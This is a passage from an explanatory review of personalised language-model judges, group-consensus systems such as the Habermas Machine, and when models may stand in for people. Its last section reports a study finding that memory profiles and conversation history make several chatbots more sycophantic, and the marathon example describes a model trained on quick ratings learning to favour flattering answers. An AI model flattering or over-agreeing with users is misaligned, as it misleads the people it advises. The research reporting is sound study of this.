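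Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons improved the most on harmlessness, from 48.2% to 58.1%, and rose from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. But the researchers picked this version after comparing 64 versions on the test judgments, so a new test would probably show smaller gains. When they corrected for the number of comparisons, only three of the 64 gains on harmlessness and none on helpfulness remained statistically significant.

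Reasons also take much longer to give than labels. A label took just under a minute and the explanation about five more, so eight explained examples took about three quarters of an hour. In that time, a person could have labelled almost 50 pairs without explaining any. The study doesn't compare these two uses of time, but accuracy hardly rose between four examples and eight, so extra labels alone might not have helped much.

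### Who gained from the examples

Individual results varied widely around the averages. On harmlessness, labels and reasons raised accuracy for 12 of the 21 annotators and lowered it for nine. One annotator's score rose from 12% to 60%, which accounts for 2.3 points of the 5.3-point average gain.

That person probably answered "neutral" most of the time. Without examples, the models predicted "neutral" for only 1% or 2% of harmlessness pairs, while people gave that answer 44% of the time. A judge that almost never predicts "neutral" will be wrong about most answers from someone who usually chooses it, and a few examples can correct this. For a more decisive person, the same examples may cause the judge to predict "neutral" wrongly.

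### Another person's examples

Examples can improve predictions without revealing anything about the person. They might only show the model what the task looks like, or that "neutral" is a common answer. Like swapping personas, the swapped-person control tests for this by predicting Carla's labels from Anna's examples, with the same model, type of data and number of examples.

| Task and number of examples | The person's own examples | Other people's examples |
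|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, one | 44.3% | 44.5% |
| Harmlessness, eight | 50.1% | 46.0% |
| Helpfulness, one | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| Helpfulness, eight | 52.5% | 48.3% |

Across all versions of the method, accuracy was 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness with people's own examples than with other people's. With other people's examples, accuracy was about the same as with no examples on harmlessness and slightly lower on helpfulness. This comparison is approximate because the control covers only the 84% of test cases for which another annotator's prediction existed.

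*PERSONAJUDGE* reports that the advantage is absent with one example and grows with more, and treats this as a sign of real personalisation. The harmlessness results fit this pattern, but on helpfulness the advantage is about four points with either one example or eight. This may be due in small part to a special rule for two helpfulness annotators. They hardly ever answered "neutral", so the researchers removed that option when predicting their labels. Those predictions therefore use a fact about each annotator however many examples the prompt contains.

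The control shows that the examples carry personal information, but not what kind. Carla's examples might show what she values in a response, or only how different two responses must be before she states a preference.

### Always predicting the most common label

The simplest way to predict a person's judgments without a language model is to always predict the label they give most often. On harmlessness, this rule was right about 50% of the time, two points more than the average over all versions of the judge. On helpfulness, the judge was right 51% of the time and the rule 47%, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14).

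Those averages include the versions with interface logs. With labels and reasons only, the judge was about level with the rule on harmlessness and seven points ahead on helpfulness. So the method has some value for helpfulness, but on harmlessness a developer could have matched its average accuracy by counting each person's labels.

The rule also had information that the judge lacked about how often the person answers "neutral". When the prompt contained two or more examples, the researchers made half of them "neutral" and half preferences. Someone who answers "neutral" 85% of the time and someone who does so 15% of the time would therefore both appear to do it half the time. Balancing ensures that the model gets examples of both kinds, but it hides one of the most useful facts about the person. Stating the person's actual rate in the prompt would be an obvious improvement to test.

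Doing as well as a rule that always predicts a person's most common label is still a low bar, because that rule can't choose between responses. If Carla's most common label is "neutral", the rule predicts "neutral" every time, even when she prefers one response.

The paper also reports results for cases where a person disagreed with the majority of the three annotators who judged the same pair. The judge was right in 36–37% of these cases, while predicting the majority label is always wrong. The paper presents this as evidence that the judge captures individuals, but random guessing among three labels would be right 33% of the time. When the judge also departed from the majority, it picked the person's label 62–63% of the time, against 50% by chance, which is better evidence. But a judge given someone else's examples might do the same, since some pairs are ambiguous for everyone.

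Across all cases with a majority, predicting the majority label was right 77–80% of the time, but this figure is inflated because the person being predicted is one of the three voters. Even if all three labelled at random, the majority label would match each of them in about 71% of these cases. The result is therefore not good evidence that other people's opinions are far more useful than a person's own examples.

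### Why "neutral" is hard to predict

Even with personal examples, the judge correctly predicted only 36% of "neutral" answers on harmlessness and 24% on helpfulness. It usually predicted a preference instead. To do better, it would need to account for how large a difference must be before a person states a preference, as well as which response they lean towards.

"Neutral" can also mean several things. Carla might find two responses equally good or equally bad, prefer each for a different reason, or not care. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate these cases. They also didn't ask anyone to judge the same pairs again, so they can't rule out that some "neutral" answers are inconsistent, and no method could predict those.

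People who answered "neutral" more often were much harder to predict on helpfulness (r = −0.89). The relationship was weak on harmlessness (r = −0.27), perhaps because someone who nearly always answers "neutral" becomes easy to predict once the judge learns this pattern. People who often disagreed with the other annotators were harder to predict on both tasks.

Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often answered "neutral" on one tended to do so on the other (r = 0.73). The judge's accuracy for a person on one task was only weakly correlated with its accuracy for that person on the other (r = 0.18). Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but a developer shouldn't assume a judge that works for Carla's emails will also work for her travel plans.

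### Written criteria from labelled pairs

Examples take up space in the prompt, and the judge has to work out for itself what they have in common. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SenseJudge*, instead turn each person's labels into written criteria. Suppose Carla has labelled ten pairs of answers to coding questions. The method then works as follows:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, writes one statement for each pair to explain her choice, such as "prefers working code to a long explanation".
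2. The judge applies each statement to all ten pairs.
3. The method tries every combination of statements, takes a majority vote within each, and keeps the combination that best matches Carla's ten labels.
4. For a new pair, the judge applies each statement in that combination separately, and the majority decides.

Ten statements can be combined in 1,023 ways, and the method picks a combination using the same ten labels it used to write the statements. As with Ryan and colleagues' search for the best persona, the chosen combination may match those labels by luck, so the method has to be tested on new pairs.

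The test uses SenseBench, a benchmark that the researchers built from real conversations with an online chatbot. Three annotators each labelled the same 1,000 pairs across eight subjects, without a tie option. The labels show the annotators' own preferences, not those of the users who wrote the requests.

| Judge model | Without personal criteria | With SenseJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.3% | 67.9% |
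| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.9% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.9% | 72.8% |

The gains are larger than most of those in *PERSONAJUDGE*, but they could depend less on information about the individual. The judge on the left has no criteria and gives a single verdict, while SenseJudge can combine several verdicts. Voting alone can make a judge more reliable. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gave the same verdict in both orders 60% of the time on its own and 68% with SenseJudge.

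The criteria may also describe what most people want. Li, Liu and colleagues applied the method to RewardBench, where the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking, and it scored 90.6%, ahead of several prompted judges. When they built SenseBench, they kept requests on which a strong model clearly outperformed a weak one, so quality that everyone recognises probably decides many of the pairs. Judging Ben's pairs with Anna's criteria would show how much of the improvement is personal.

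### Criteria from what a person has written

Many people have never labelled a pair of responses but have written hundreds of reviews or posts. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such texts to produce a personal rubric, a list of criteria that a response either meets or doesn't. The data come from 2,242 Amazon reviewers, 2,452 Reddit users and 827 writers of news headlines.

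An 8-billion-parameter language model reads up to ten of a person's recent texts and proposes criteria, each about one property. The method then checks each criterion against those texts and discards any they don't consistently meet. This removes criteria based on quirks of a single review, but it would keep a criterion such as "is written in English".

The researchers therefore train the model to write criteria that distinguish the person's next text from five machine-written versions. A text's score s is its average score on the criteria, from 0 to 1. The main part of the training reward is

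product over the five versions of sigmoid(20 × (s(person's text) − s(machine's text)))

If the person's text scores 0.1 higher than each of the five versions, each factor is 0.88 and the product is 0.53. If all six texts score the same, each factor is 0.5 and the product is 0.03. Criteria that any competent text would meet therefore give a product close to zero.

The next table shows how often a much larger language model judged that a text met every criterion in the rubric. The results are for the version of the method that also rewards a high score for the person's own text.

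| Task | The person's own text | Best machine imitation | Model with no data about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

The rubrics easily reject text from a model that knows nothing about the person, but they barely separate the person's own text from a good imitation. For Amazon reviews, the two pass rates imply that both the person's text and the imitation passed in at least 83% of cases, so a pass mark would not have distinguished them in those cases. The training also used several of the same imitation methods as the test, and imitations made with a new method might pass more often.

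Training greatly improved coverage, the share of people for whom the method produced a usable rubric. On Amazon reviews, coverage rose from 49% to 99%. With only two past texts per person, the best imitation passed slightly more often than the person's own review. The person's own review needed about eight past texts to lead by 1.9 points.

None of these people labelled a response, so the study can show whether a text resembles their writing but not whether they would choose it. Carla may write long, rambling reviews and still want short answers from a chatbot. Qiu and colleagues call their method a proxy and accept that only users can define their own preferences. Testing the method as a personal judge would require asking the reviewers to choose between responses.

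### How to validate a personal judge

A developer can combine these controls into one test:

1. Collect first-person labels from each test user on the kind of responses the judge will assess. Set some aside for testing, and keep all pairs from one conversation on the same side of the split. Have each person judge some test pairs again a few days later to measure their consistency.
2. Choose the model, the number of examples and any certainty threshold without looking at the test labels.
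3. Predict the same test labels in four ways: with the personal judge, with the same judge and no personal data, with the same judge and other people's examples, and with the person's most common label in the example set.
4. Report the results for each person, along with coverage, meaning the share of people and of judgments for which the judge gives an answer at all.

If the test presents two options in random order, predicting the most common label is useless, because "A" and "B" have no fixed meaning across pairs. A rule based on a simple habit can replace this, such as always predicting the longer response for someone who usually picked the longer one before.

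The developer should also report accuracy over everyone, using the non-personal judge's answer wherever the personal judge gives none. Otherwise, leaving out people with little history can inflate the reported accuracy.

Measuring a gain for one person takes more labels from that person than measuring an average gain over many people. Suppose exactly one of the two judges, personal or non-personal, is right on 30% of test pairs, and the personal judge is 10 points more accurate overall. With 60 labels, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the gain could be chance. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes nearly 120 labels.

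These invented results show why the breakdown is worth the trouble.

| Prediction | Anna | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal judge | 60% | 66% | 70% | 65% |
| Judge with no personal data | 62% | 60% | 20% | 47% |
| Judge with other people's examples | 63% | 59% | 30% | 51% |
| Most common label | 40% | 45% | 80% | 55% |

The personal judge has by far the best average, but it beats all three controls only for Ben. Anna's own examples don't improve its predictions for her. Carla answers "neutral" 80% of the time, and the judge predicts her answers less accurately than always guessing "neutral" would. The developer would have to look at the 20% of pairs on which she stated a preference to find out whether the judge can predict her preferences at all.

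## Using models of individuals to write a statement that a group accepts

A personal judge predicts which response Carla would pick for herself. But Anna, Ben and Carla sometimes have to sign the same text, such as the rules of a shared house or a reply to a public consultation. A language model can write many drafts, and a model of each person can predict how much that person would agree with each draft. Someone still has to decide how to weigh Carla's objections against Anna and Ben's approval.

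In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind built a system of this kind for political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. They trained and tested it with 3,211 people in the UK, sorted into 746 small groups.

### From five opinions to one statement

For each question, the procedure was as follows:

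1. Each member of a group of four or five rated a one-line position, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They then had five minutes to write their own opinion in 10 to 200 words.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read the question and the opinions and drafted 16 statements.
3. A reward model read the question, one person's opinion and one draft, and returned a score for how much that person would agree. Five people and 16 drafts gave 80 scores.
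4. A social welfare function, which is a rule that turns several people's predicted approval into one score for the group, combined the scores for each draft.
5. The same people saw the draft with the highest group score and rated both how far they agreed with it and how well written it was.

The reward model is personalised to Carla using only the paragraph she has just written, with no user identifier or past choices. Because that paragraph is about the question at hand, the model avoids the new-user problem and much of the persona sparsity that limits demographic profiles.

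To train the reward model, the researchers turned earlier participants' agreement ratings into about 10,400 preference pairs, excluding pairs whose ratings differed by a point or less. They fine-tuned the drafting model on statements that earlier groups had rated highly for quality, rather than agreement, so that its drafts would keep taking different positions.

### The mean, the minimum and what lies between

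Bakker and colleagues use a family of social welfare functions from welfare economics:

W = ((u_1^(1−α) + u_2^(1−α) + ... + u_n^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

Here u_i is person i's predicted agreement, and α, which is zero or more, sets how strongly the function penalises inequality. When α is 0, W is the ordinary mean, which the paper calls utilitarian. The formula is undefined at α = 1, where W is instead the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores). As α approaches infinity, W approaches the lowest score in the group. This version is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls.

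Suppose the reward model predicts these levels of agreement with two drafts.

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 |
| Carla | 2 | 4 |
| Mean (α = 0) | **5.00** | 4.67 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.38 | **4.64** |
| Minimum (α = ∞) | 2 | **4** |

The mean selects A, which Anna and Ben like very much and Carla dislikes. The other two rules select B, which nobody likes very much. The choice switches between A and B at an α of about 0.59, and a developer can't determine from the predictions alone which side of that value to choose.

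The scores that go into the formula are also a problem, because only the differences between a person's scores matter in training. Adding 4 to all of Carla's scores would fit her labels equally well. A would then score (7, 6, 6) and B (5, 5, 8). A would still lead by a third of a point on the mean, but the geometric mean and the minimum would now favour A as well. Bakker and colleagues say they assume "for simplicity" that scores are comparable between people. The training loss does not ensure this, and the minimum depends on the assumption far more than the mean does.

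### How the groups rated the statements

In the main tests, the system chose drafts by the mean. In over 70% of comparisons, the group agreed more on average with its statements than with those from the same language model given only a prompt.

The researchers also had people rate the opinions that other members of their group had written. They compared each person's favourite of these opinions with that person's favourite of three machine-written statements. The statement got the higher rating 65% of the time, or 59.5% on topics that hadn't come up in training. This is a fairly easy test, because nobody had written their opinion to please the others.

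In about half the rounds, the group was divided over the original one-line position. In 40.8% of these divided rounds, the system produced a statement with unanimous support, meaning that everyone at least "somewhat agreed". This was a modest improvement on the baselines, which were 33.8% for Chinchilla with a simple prompt and no examples, and 31.9% for the fine-tuned drafting model without any predictions about individuals.

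Unanimity may also have been easier to reach than it sounds. Participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers used the repeated ratings to screen out inconsistent people, keeping 69% of participants in the evaluation data. If the analysis counted only the remaining participants, a group of five would usually have had three or four raters. The formula for unanimity also leaves out neutral ratings, so a participant who neither agreed nor disagreed couldn't prevent unanimity.

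To better test whether the statements suited a particular group, the researchers withheld one or two members' opinions from the system for some statements, without telling anyone. Those members' agreement was 0.47 points lower than that of the members whose opinions were included (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings were only 0.10 points lower, which could be chance. So the statements reflected the opinions the system was given, rather than just having general appeal. The excluded opinions were missing from both the drafting prompt and the reward model's predictions, so the test can't show which omission lowered agreement.

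### How much the individual predictions added

Once the models are trained, the only step that uses predictions about individuals is reranking, which picks the best of 16 drafts. In a regression on people's agreement ratings, reranking added 0.12 on the log-odds scale (standard error 0.05) compared with showing them a single draft. If someone had a 50% chance of giving a statement at least a certain rating, a gain of 0.12 would raise that chance to 53%. On new topics the gain was 0.26, which would raise the same 50% chance to 56%. Fine-tuning the drafting model had a larger effect than reranking on familiar topics, adding 0.40 over a prompt with examples.

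Even the 0.12 gain may not all come from knowing who is in the group. Bakker and colleagues note that the reward model could have been picking clear, sensible drafts that almost anyone would prefer. Reranking raised quality ratings as well as agreement, which fits this explanation. The researchers didn't rerank the same drafts with a pooled reward model or with another group's opinions, so we can't tell how much of the small gain came from modelling the group's own members.

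The choice of social welfare function made no reliable difference. The researchers had the system pick statements by the mean, geometric mean or minimum, and then scored the real ratings by each rule. No rule's statements scored highest on that rule. The only difference unlikely to be due to chance was the opposite of what would be expected, as statements chosen by the mean scored higher on the minimum than statements chosen by the minimum.

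An example from the paper suggests one reason. Four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. Three opposed a ban and one supported it.

| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Participant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system: ban it in public places, but not in the home | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Without reranking: ban it in the home if children are present | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Every participant rated the full system's statement higher, so every value of α would choose it. The welfare function matters only when one draft is better for some people and worse for others, as in the invented example above. Sixteen drafts from one model may seldom differ in that way. Bakker and colleagues explain the null result similarly, noting that choosing by the mean had already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters. The difficulty of comparing scores between people could be another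 cause.

A high-scoring draft doesn't have to be a synthesis either. When one group was asked whether the government should subsidise house prices, the chosen statement was one new sentence followed by one participant's opinion, copied word for word and still in the first person singular. Another member of that group opposed subsidies altogether.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a successor built by several of the same researchers. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system still drafts 16 statements and predicts each person's view of them from that person's written opinion, but it combines the predictions by voting.

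The system uses the predicted scores to rank the drafts for each person. It then applies the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares drafts two at a time and counts how many people rank each one higher. A draft that beats all the others wins. If no draft does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the rule traces chains of victories from one draft to another and measures the strength of each chain by its narrowest victory.

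This removes the need to compare scores between people, since adding 4 to all of Carla's scores doesn't change her ranking. It also makes exaggeration less useful. Suppose Carla writes a stronger opinion than she holds, and the reward model now predicts 1 for A and 5 for B. B now has the higher mean score, but A still wins the vote two to one. The Schulze method also handles near-copies, which matter when one model writes all the candidates. If three of five people favour A and the drafts include three versions of it, counting only first choices could give each version one vote and let a rival with two votes win.

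Rankings, though, omit the strength of people's preferences. A beats B by two votes to one whether Carla slightly prefers B or can't stand A, so the method loses the information that made B win under the geometric mean and the minimum.

The other change is that participants give feedback. They see several of the statements that win these simulated elections, rank them, and write a critique of the top-ranked one. The system uses the critiques to draft and select new statements, which participants also rank. Finally, participants choose between the first winner and the revised one. The system therefore uses its predictions only to shortlist statements, and participants decide which one wins.

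The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, most of them from a crowdsourcing website. In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Group members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the Habermas Machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer on average (126 words against 105), but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for this. This comparison had no critique stage.

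Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64–68% of choices. They might have favoured the revision simply because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but some of the new statements came from a system that wasn't given them. Participants ranked the statements based on the critiques higher.

The two projects seem to disagree about the value of predicting individuals. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that tests that removed parts of the Habermas Machine showed the simulated election was "most responsible" for the statements people endorsed highly. The paper doesn't give the size of the effect, and the simulated election combines having many drafts to choose from, predicting each person's ranking, and counting the votes. The finding is compatible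 with a reward model that mostly recognises good statements.

The reward model benefited from training on this task. It had 1.4 billion parameters, but the researchers found evidence that the Habermas Machine worked better than a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model. Both models are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well prompting a current model would work.

### How minorities fare

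A system that looks for broad approval could write down only what most people think. Tessler and colleagues checked for this by converting each opinion and statement into an embedding and measuring where it lay on a line from "no" to "yes". They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each statement's position. If three people are at +1 and two are at −1, a statement that weights everyone equally lies at 0.2, and one that gives the minority half the total weight lies at 0.

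On average, the minority made up 29% of a group and had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statement. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36, probably because the initial statement leaned towards the majority and so gave the minority more to criticise.

That is encouraging, but the measure is crude. A text's place on the line shows how far it leans towards yes or no, not whether it includes the minority's reasons. The places of people's opinions on the line had a correlation of 0.64 with their own ratings of the issue. Even with an average weight of 0.36, the minority may have had hardly any influence in some groups. When 155 outsiders compared statements by the machine and the human mediators, they rated the machine's as better at capturing the majority's view but found no difference in whether the minority's view was included.

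People's opinions, however, tended to move toward the majority, which grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20–26%. A minority can therefore get more than its share of the text and still lose members. Those members might have changed their minds because they heard good arguments or because they felt outnumbered. The researchers found no sign that merely seeing more majority-leaning statements caused the shift.

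People also have less equal influence if the model predicts some of their votes badly. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that a reward model may wrongly predict the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. If it ranks the drafts wrongly for Carla, she has in effect voted for something she doesn't want. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions, and asking for more information from anyone whose preferences the model predicts with low confidence. The critique stage already offers some protection, but only after the shortlist has been drawn up.

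Another risk is that minority views could be lost in larger groups. The experiments used groups of up to five, but the 2026 paper proposes splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then repeating the process with groups of ten tables. Suppose 40% of the 1,000 hold a minority view, the seating is random, and every statement simply follows the majority at its table. The minority would have at least six of the ten seats at about 17% of the tables. At the next level, it would have at least six of the ten tables in only about 0.2% of the groups, so its view would almost certainly disappear. The Habermas Machine's statements are compromises, so they wouldn't exclude the minority this severely, but a small tilt towards the majority could still add up over three levels. The size of this effect is unknown because the paper only proposes the scheme and calls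 for tests.

### Agreeing with a text and agreeing on a policy

Two people can endorse the same statement and still want different laws. People might approve a statement because it is vague, because each side interprets it differently, or because it only mentions points that nobody disputed. The smoking statement opened with a ban on smoking in public places, which was not the question.

Tessler and colleagues say that people may accept a statement because it came out of a fair process, even if it doesn't fully match their own view, and they don't claim that endorsement means agreement on policy. In their 2026 paper, they define common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of the conversation without necessarily believing it. They also warn that seeking endorsement from much larger groups might produce short, bland statements.

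Participants rated the one-line position on each issue before and after the discussion. The researchers defined group agreement as the percentage of members on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side. Agreement rose by about eight percentage points. In a group of five, one person changing sides to join the majority raises it by 40 points, so the average gain equals roughly one such change in every five discussions. In a separate set of groups, where people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, agreement didn't change.

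The mediation therefore seems to have moved some people, though not many. In a survey after each round, participants reported no change in their view 60% of the time. Yet 67% of the time, they picked the final group statement over their own original opinion as best expressing what they now thought. Many people evidently adopted the group's wording without feeling that they had changed their minds, perhaps because the statement expressed their view better than they had, or because it was easy to accept.

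The effect may depend on having a good common statement, whether a person or a machine writes it. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged to a similar extent in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

In a further experiment, 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population discussed nine issues over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. None of these groups was making a real decision, and people might defend their positions harder if a law depended on the outcome. Asking participants to vote on specific measures, with costs attached, after they had endorsed a statement would test more directly whether the agreement carries over to policy.

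A group can also agree on a statement while misinformed. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine gives participants no information and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. The citizens' assembly likewise left out the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear.

Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. The same paper cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of target, training data and voting rule builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for. The example of statements A and B supports this, since changing the rule changes the winner even when the predictions stay the same.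 *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the Habermas Machine in Communications of the ACM, accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation.

Tessler and colleagues have partial answers. A group statement can record a disagreement instead of hiding it, for example by saying that the group accepts one point and is split on another. They concede that people who never speak to each other may miss out on building trust and empathy. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If those people stay away, their views will have no weight under any voting rule.

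### Several statements instead of one

Where no single statement suits everyone, a group can publish several. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, developed a way to choose a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should speak for 20 people. The method works like this:

1. Find the statement that makes the 20th-highest rating among the 100 people as high as possible, so that 20 of them like it a lot.
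2. Assign it to the 20 people who would rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining 80 people, and so on until everyone has a statement.

This requires a language model to write new statements that a given number of people would like, and to predict any person's rating of any statement. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model did both perfectly, the list would have a property they call balanced justified representation. The property guarantees that if 20 or more people would all rate some possible statement 5 or higher, even one nobody has written, at least one of those people is assigned a statement that he or she rates 5 or higher.

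This protects minorities in a way that a single statement can't, but the guarantee is weaker than the word "representation" implies. Satisfying one member of a group of 20 is enough to meet it, and it doesn't cover groups smaller than 20.

The proof assumes perfect predictions, so Fish and colleagues tested how accurate GPT-4o's predictions were. They asked 100 US residents to write about their views on abortion and to rate five example statements from 0 to 6. GPT-4o then predicted one of a person's ratings from their written answers, their other four ratings and their reasons for those four. The average error was 0.93 points. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

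They also checked whether the model was only distinguishing popular statements from unpopular ones, or generous raters from strict ones. It ordered two ratings correctly 83.3% of the time when both were of the same statement and 87.4% when both came from the same person. The paper concludes that the predictions capture how a particular person responds to a particular statement, but the checks don't quite show that. A model that simply added a person's generosity to a statement's popularity could do better than chance on both, because people rating the same statement still differ in generosity, and statements rated by the same person still differ in popularity. Scoring such a model would show whether GPT-4o does more than this. On abortion, where a statement that pleases one side annoys the other, the simpler model would probably do much worse than GPT-4o.

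These predictions look far better than those of the digital twins in the Columbia mega-study, but the task was also much easier because the prompt contained the person's own account of the same issue.

Writing the statements was harder than predicting the ratings. GPT-4o wrote good statements for a group of like-minded people but was poor at finding such a group among the participants. So the researchers had it score each person on 50 features, such as particular concerns about abortion, and then used a conventional clustering method to group people with similar scores.

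In the final trial, a new sample of 100 people rated how well their assigned statement captured their view. Eighty-four chose "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels, and only one chose a level below "well". This is a strong result for the process as a whole, but it can't be credited to the predictions alone, because having five statements makes it much easier to find one that fits each person.

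### Sending a model in someone's place

In all these systems, people still have to write their opinions and read the results. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that this is now the main limit on large discussions, because a machine can summarise thousands of opinions quickly, but each participant must keep coming back to read and write as the discussion develops. It proposes giving that work to AI representatives.

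The idea is a few years older. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), which Jarrett and colleagues first presented at a workshop in 2023, explores training a language model to act for one person in a group decision. Unlike the reward model in the Habermas Machine, which only ranks drafts, a representative has to express the person's preferences in words. It could, for example, write Carla's critique of a draft as well as vote on it. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned language models for this role in a consensus-finding task and report that the approach is feasible.

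A representative resembles a digital twin, but its mistakes can affect the rest of the group. A twin that gets Carla's survey answer wrong produces one wrong answer, whereas a representative that misstates her objection can change what the group writes next, and the other members then respond to a view that nobody holds. In the Habermas Machine, Carla's own critique also corrects a poor prediction of her ranking. That check is lost if the same model supplies both the prediction and the critique.

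Checking whether the group reaches the same decision with representatives as with the real people is a weak test of whether each person is well represented, though it would be reasonable if only the decision mattered. When Anna and Ben both prefer statement A, the group chooses A by majority whatever Carla's representative does, so a representative that got her vote wrong every time would still pass.

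## Deciding when a prediction may stand in for the person

An AI representative that votes for Carla can do her more harm than a personal judge that helps test a chatbot, even if both predict her equally well. How accurate a prediction has to be depends on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anybody could ask her instead.

Suppose a wrong guess costs Carla L seconds and a question costs her c seconds. A model that is right with probability p saves her time by guessing only if

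(1 − p) × L < c

If an answer of the wrong length wastes ten seconds and asking what length the person wants takes five, guessing saves time on average when the model is right more than half the time. If the wrong train ticket takes an hour to sort out and confirming the booking takes 30 seconds, the model has to be right more than 99% of the time. Personal judges are far less accurate than that when they predict people's choices between responses.

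Product testing is the use where prediction errors matter least, because individual errors can average out over many comparisons. The people whose data the personas are based on should have agreed to this use. The developer also needs some new first-person labels for each version of the product, to catch errors that don't average out because they all favour the same chatbot.

An assistant that advises Carla has to serve her better with her profile than without it. She can reject bad advice, but only if she knows it rests partly on a guess about her. So the profile should require her consent, and she should be able to read it, correct it and switch it off.

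Deciding in Carla's place requires much more. She should have authorised that kind of decision beforehand, and the evidence of the model's accuracy should come from similar decisions. Someone must also have the time and the power to stop a decision before it takes effect. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI agents for planning future medical care, also identifies oversight of when such agents start and stop as a key problem. If a model can ask Carla, it usually should. The choice is harder when nobody can ask her, because the alternative to the model's prediction is then somebody else's guess.

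### What a model of a person should be faithful to

Suppose Carla has hurt her knee and asks a chatbot whether she should still run a marathon in six weeks. It writes three answers. The first praises her determination and tells her to run. The second offers a cautious training plan and says plainly that she may have to drop out. The third tells her to skip the race.

She enjoys the first answer most when she reads it. On a calm day she would say that she wants honest advice and that this race matters more to her than a few months of pain, which favours the second. The third is best for her knee and perhaps for her overall. A model would recommend a different answer depending on whether it is meant to match her immediate choice, the value she endorses on reflection, or her interests.

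A model trained on quick ratings learns what the person prefers in the moment. Suppose Carla prefers the admiring answer to the cautious one 80% of the time when she rates them immediately, but would prefer the cautious one 90% of the time if she rated them after the race. A developer who collects only immediate ratings will train a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 in favour of admiration. More ratings of the same kind make that estimate more precise but don't reverse it. The usual checks won't reveal the problem. The model's predictions will match held-back ratings, and a retest three days later may only show that Carla consistently likes praise.

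To learn what she values on reflection, the developer has to collect different labels, such as ratings she gives weeks later. These are slow to collect and also flawed, since her verdict after the race will depend partly on whether her knee held up. Her interests are harder still to learn, because her labels can't be used to settle what they are, and somebody has to decide what counts as good for her.

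### Assistants that remember their users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user too much. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether information about the user makes it worse. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges brought their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models either a participant's conversation history or a memory profile, a summary of the user like those commercial chatbots keep. The models answered requests for personal advice, and a language-model judge assessed whether the answers were too agreeable.

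With memory profiles, agreement sycophancy rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout didn't change significantly with a profile but became 25% more sycophantic with the full history. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with either.

Part of the increase in sycophancy seems to come from having any long conversation in the prompt, not from knowledge of the person. Synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the participant raised sycophancy by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models date from 2025, and the GPT 5.1 result suggests that personal context needn't make an assistant more agreeable, so a developer has to measure the effect for each model.

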